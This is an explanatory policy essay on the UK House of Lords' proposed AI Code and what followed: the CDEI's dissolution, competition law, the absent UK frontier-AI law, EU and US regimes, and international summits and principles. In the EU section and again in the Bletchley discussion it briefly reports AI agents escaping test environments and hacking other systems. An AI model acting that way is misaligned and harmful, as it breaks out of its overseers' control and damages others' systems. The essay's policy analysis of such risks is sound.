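In December 2020, the House of Lords Liaison Committee, which follows up on earlier inquiries, published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*. The committee called for a move from deciding what the ethics of AI should be to building them into systems, and wanted the Centre to publish national standards for this. The Lords had asked the Centre for much the same thing in their first report, more than two years earlier.

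The Centre moved further from an enforcement role. In a ministerial statement, Whittingdale (2021) announced changes to its role and advisory board because a review had found that responsible innovation needed "more active support". According to Computer Weekly, the board's original job had been to spot gaps in governance and advise on regulation, but the Centre came to focus on practical guidance, such as a transparency standard for algorithms in public bodies. The board closed in September 2023. In February 2024, the government announced the Centre's new name in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. The name highlighted its work helping organisations adopt AI.

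The unit lasted less than a year under that name. In *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit announced that its teams were joining other parts of the science and technology department. Those working on AI assurance, or ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy, went to the AI Opportunities Unit. A minister later told Parliament that the new name had not changed the Centre's remit, though its functions had evolved over time (Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*). Penketh reports in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that a new prime minister then abolished the department and shared out its functions.

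The Centre that would have overseen companies signing the AI Code in 2018 no longer exists. Perhaps ministers would have kept it if it had been running the code. But they could rename it and break it up by announcement, so it was poorly suited to protecting a charter.

### British law in December 2026

Parliament has since passed a law that does some of what Giddens wanted, but it is a competition law. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can designate a very large company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. It can then set rules for the company's conduct in that activity, including rules against using data unfairly, and order wider remedies, which could include making the company share data with rivals. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In October 2025,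 the authority designated Google for its search service, and both Apple and Google for their mobile platforms.

This is the closest thing in British law to the enforcement clause of the 1215 Magna Carta. The authority decides which companies to restrain, and they cannot opt out. It can also fine them heavily. But the law covers fair treatment of users and rivals, so it offers little protection against an AI model that deceives its testers or breaks into someone's computer.

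Britain still has no general AI law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that the country had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, the most capable models. The government's AI Security Institute tests such models, but it is not a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate. It is not guaranteed to see models before release or hear about incidents, and companies need not act when it disagrees with them about safety. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt deployment, and said that a legal duty on developers to prevent harm might be needed.

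The government does not want such a law. According to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026), the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated alone. He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) shows that the official position has changed little since the committee's paragraph 386, although the committee had included the qualifier "at this stage".

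Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, is right that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Britain acted alone when it designated Google and Apple, and both still do business there. Reynolds is right that Britain could lose out by doing so. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the European Union (EU) for about five months after their American launch and blamed EU competition rules. But that delay is a much smaller loss than the one Reynolds described.

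Constantin, citing The Guardian, writes that officials also fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. If they are right, American AI companies can already punish Britain for regulating them, and that power supports comparing them to kings better than any argument in Giddens's essay does.

The government has not been entirely consistent. In October 2026 it proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The same month, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. By December, they had decided to seek international agreement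 before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

### The European and American models

The EU can already enforce its own AI rules without an international agreement. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A company with a global turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The rules bind providers without their agreement, and providers can avoid them only by staying out of a market of some 450 million people.

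It is too early to tell how the Commission will use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts this testing as research, so the first big case may depend on whether the Commission has any authority over such testing.

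The American model is more like the AI Code. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies probably have more reason to keep these promises than they would have had with the AI Code, because Trump's government can award them contracts or make trouble for them.

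Outside auditors could also be an improvement on the Centre, which would have had no right to see a company's records. But the companies will hire the auditors, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to go easy on it. AI auditing is also barely a profession yet. Penketh describes a new government-backed project in Britain to turn it into one. The American auditors are due to be in place a month before the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which are expected by 31 January 2027.

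## How a British charter was meant to influence other countries

Giddens says very little in his essay about how a British charter would spread, and he doesn't explain why other countries would follow Britain. He writes that the AI Code should be "developed both nationally and internationally", that international agreements on AI are "likely to be difficult but extremely important", and that a global summit of political leaders is urgent.

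His remark about the code resembles one in *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*, UK Parliament's press notice for the committee's report. The notice describes a code that "can be adopted nationally, and internationally". In the report itself, the committee does not mention other countries when it sets out the code, and it leaves international agreement to the summit.

### The case for British leadership

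The reasoning missing from the essay is in paragraphs 393 to 403 of the report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Nvidia had told the committee that the government of one Chinese city, Tianjin, had announced a $5 billion investment in AI, and that Baidu and Google were investing an estimated $20–30 billion in AI research. According to Microsoft, China and India each produced 300,000 computer science graduates in a year when Britain produced 7,000. The committee concluded that vague talk of Britain "leading" in AI was "unrealistic and unhelpful". It wanted Britain to choose a role that suited it, as Canada had done by attracting researchers back from the United States, and Germany by concentrating on manufacturing.

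It chose ethics as Britain's role. It thought democratic societies wanted shared principles for AI and that neither the United States nor China was likely to supply them. The American administration seemed uninterested, and a few companies dominated American AI so heavily that a debate among equals was unlikely. China showed few signs of wanting to limit its own intrusive uses of AI. Britain had strong universities, leading law firms, the BBC, a long history of diplomacy, and AI start-ups close to a large financial industry that could test ethical AI in practice. Britain could "lead by example" by settling its own principles first.

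Giddens made a shorter version of the argument in the Lords debate of 19 November 2018. He said Britain could not hope to match Chinese or American investment, but could still have "a pioneering role" if the state intervened actively. His main example of British reach was DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go player, Ke Jie, in 2017. He said that 280 million people in China watched the matches and the defeat had been called China's Sputnik moment. This example does not help the committee's case, because Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 and the matches gave China a reason to join an AI race, which the committee hoped to prevent.

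The committee was right that Britain could not compete on money. Even France has outspent it. In Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2024), a peer said the French government had spent an estimated €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60% more than the British government.

The committee's argument is flawed because it rules out the United States and China and concludes that Britain has a "unique opportunity" without considering whether the European Union (EU) might take the role instead. The EU's new data protection law was about to take effect, its ethics advisers had published their own AI principles in March 2018, and Britain was about to give up its vote on EU law.

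Britain's universities and law firms could help it write good principles, but they gave foreign governments and companies no reason to adopt those principles. The EU can offer access to a large market, and Britain was more likely to follow it on regulation than to lead it. In Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022), the committee's former chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, acknowledged that Britain would need some conformity with the EU's AI Act because the act reached beyond the EU's borders. A year later, according to IET's *UK must regulate AI or risk falling behind, MPs warn*, a Commons committee feared that the act would "become the de facto standard and be hard to displace".

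Clement-Jones had also given a more defensive reason for British leadership. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he warned that without it, companies such as Cambridge Analytica might set precedents for unethical uses of AI. Cambridge Analytica was itself based in London, which gave Britain a good reason to improve its own rules but made them less convincing as a model for other countries.

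### Companies that leave and countries that compete

ORBIT, a British research body on responsible innovation in computing, told the committee that the leading technology companies "can easily change jurisdiction". It concluded that Britain must seek close international cooperation, first of all with the EU.

This objection is strong against rules for developers but weaker against rules for services. A company can move its laboratory from London to California in response to a British rule on how to train AI, but if it stops serving British customers, it loses the revenue from them. The threat to leave is therefore more believable in a small market than in a large one, which supports ORBIT's advice to start with the EU.

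The online grocer Ocado warned instead that Britain must not over-regulate compared with China, where it said a relative lack of regulation was speeding up experiments with data and AI. The government was sympathetic. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), the minister Lord Henley recalled the rule requiring a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car. The peer who cited the French figures in 2024 likewise warned that Britain would fall behind if it focused solely on managing risks.

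A voluntary code would hardly have slowed Ocado down. The warning applies better to the committee's demand that companies delay some AI systems until the systems can explain their decisions. A British company that waited might lose business to a foreign competitor that didn't.

The committee went further than either witness. In paragraph 399, it admitted that whatever Britain decided would be "for naught" if the rest of the world went another way, and it took this as a reason for a summit. Researchers at Cambridge had warned the committee of an AI arms race in which countries might neglect safety and ethics to get ahead. Each country may then keep its rules loose for fear of falling behind the others, even if all of them would prefer stricter rules. An agreement would let them tighten their rules together.

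That reasoning is sound, but it depends on the countries with the loosest rules joining, and they have the most to give up. In one encouraging sign, the Chinese government wrote to the committee that it hoped for "closer communication and co-operation" with Britain on AI.

A British charter could do some good even if other countries ignored it, so "for naught" is also too pessimistic. If Britain required banks to explain why they refuse loans, British applicants would benefit whatever China did. Britain can do much less alone about fake news from Russia, or about an AI model that hackers anywhere can use against British hospitals. A summit was most useful for these cross-border dangers.

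### The London summit

The committee wanted the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Governments, companies large and small, academics and civil society would attend "on as equal a footing as possible" and develop a common framework for the ethical development and deployment of AI. Giddens describes it as a summit "of political leaders", which leaves out companies, academics and civil society. His version better suits a charter against corporate power, since companies would not help write it. He may only have been abbreviating, though.

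The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy replied in June 2018. It quoted the recommendation in full but did not use the word "summit" in its answer. It said its new AI bodies would show "global leadership", then described a package of up to £950 million to support the British AI industry.

Nobody pressed hard for the summit. When the Lords debated the report that November, Clement-Jones gave the government a "mixed scorecard", but the speeches on Parallel Parliament show that neither he nor Lord Henley raised it. Giddens, who had called the summit urgent in the spring, did not raise it either. By the time of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the peers following up the inquiry were welcoming Britain's part in founding the Global Partnership on AI, an international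 forum.

By then there was less for a London summit to do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, had adopted principles for AI in May 2019. The following month the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles based on them. Governments thus had a common set of non-binding principles six months before the committee's deadline.

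### Bletchley Park and the later summits

Britain held a global AI summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, almost four years after that deadline. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chose to hold it at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing had worked on breaking German codes. Newsio's *UK MPs call for global alliance to tackle AI misuse* (2023) reports that a Commons committee had advised Britain to work with countries that shared its democratic values. Sunak also invited China, and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the EU.

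The summit's agenda was much narrower than the one the Lords had proposed. It covered the most capable AI models, which people might misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or lose control of. The signatories recognised these risks and promised to cooperate, but set no rules. Several governments and companies also agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The guest list was narrower too, and more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and others complained that the summit had shut out the people AI would affect most.

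In a report on large language models, another Lords committee said the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high‑stakes AI safety" (House of Lords, 2024). The complaint was reasonable if ministers were neglecting unfair decisions and data monopolies. But Sunak had picked the problems that most needed other countries' help, and the recent hacking by escaped AI agents makes those problems look more serious.

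Other countries also followed Britain's example when it launched its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) at the time of the summit. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada soon had similar bodies. This is the best evidence for the committee's belief that Britain could lead by example. But these countries copied an organisation with staff who could test models, which was scarce, rather than a list of principles, of which there were already many.

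The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced something like an international AI Code. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks within limits. Like the AI Code, these promises were voluntary, and the companies set the limits themselves.

In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. These were reasonable criticisms, but the statement was closer in subject to the Lords' proposed framework than anything agreed at Bletchley was. Britain no longer sets the agenda for these summits, and the next one, held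 by India in New Delhi in February 2026, put more emphasis on economic development and access to AI.

### The five principles abroad

The committee's principles got attention abroad. The World Economic Forum (2018) described them within days, though it wrongly said that the British government had published the report. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018) includes the AI Code among 27 sets of principles, and Clarke includes the Lords' principles in a comparison of 22. These lists show that many such sets existed and that researchers noticed the committee's principles, but they don't show whether anybody followed them.

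The strongest claim for the charter's influence rests on *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019), which sorts 47 principles from six prominent documents, including the Lords' report, under five headings. Floridi and Cowls took four of the headings from medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) and added a fifth, explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. They write that an EU expert group largely adopted this framework in its ethics guidelines, which then influenced the OECD's principles.

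If so, the Lords' principles reached 42 countries through two academics and an EU committee. Floridi sat on the EU group, so he was in a good position to know, but he also had a reason to favour this account. Even if he is right, the Lords probably contributed little. Three of the other five documents also covered all five headings, so the framework would have looked much the same without the Lords. One of the three, the Asilomar principles of 2017, already used the phrase "common good". All six documents came from Western democracies or global initiatives, and Floridi and Cowls accept that the framework needs views from elsewhere, including China.

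The British charter may have influenced the OECD more directly, but this is unproven. The OECD agreed to set up an expert group in May 2018, a month after the Lords reported, and the group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's list of the group's members includes one British official, Edward Teather of the Office for Artificial Intelligence, and nobody from the Lords committee. The United States, which the committee had thought unlikely to lead, sent three officials, and a South Korean vice-minister chaired the group.

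The OECD's principles resemble those of the Lords committee, but their content gives little evidence of borrowing. Both sets call for AI that benefits people, respects privacy, treats people fairly and can be explained, but so did most lists of AI principles at the time. The OECD's have no equivalent of the Lords' ban on AI with the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive. Unlike the committee's five principles and Giddens's version, they make the organisations and people who develop or operate AI accountable for it.

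The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU signed it the day it opened. The Lords committee cannot have given the Council the idea, because ORBIT's evidence to the committee already mentioned the Council's proposals for a common legal framework. The treaty is also weakest in the areas where Giddens's charter is most ambitious, since it lets each country decide how to deal with private companies and excludes national defence.

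In 2022, Britain was still opposing legal limits on autonomous weapons in international talks, as Clement-Jones complained. Governments in Geneva did not agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026, and they left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

A clearer British export came from outside the inquiry. The government worked with the World Economic Forum on guidelines for public bodies that buy AI, which led to a toolkit for other countries to adapt, "AI procurement in a box". The achievement is modest, but officials can apply a checklist to a contract more easily than they can apply a commitment to the common good.

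### China, the United States and the EU

In the essay, Giddens wrote that China had the most powerful array of supercomputers in the world and was "close to assuming the lead in developing AI". China is still close but has not taken the lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

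By July 2023, Giddens was pessimistic about global regulation. He told the Lords that tensions between Russia, China and the West were likely to disrupt it. He called the EU's plan the most extensive he had seen and supported its aim of balancing opportunity and risk, but thought the speed of innovation would make that balance very difficult to achieve. He did not mention a pioneering role for Britain.

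Giddens was right about the EU, which passed its AI Act the next year. His prediction about geopolitics was only partly right. Rivalry has made a broad agreement harder, but it has also given the United States and China a reason to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for much the same reason, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how dangerous a misunderstanding could be.

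Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on human involvement.

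An unwritten promise about weapons falls far short of a common ethical framework, and it does not protect privacy or fairness. But if the two governments kept it, it would do more than any British code could to uphold the charter's ban on giving AI autonomous power to hurt people. Britain is not part of these talks, although its ministers are waiting for an international agreement before they introduce an AI law.
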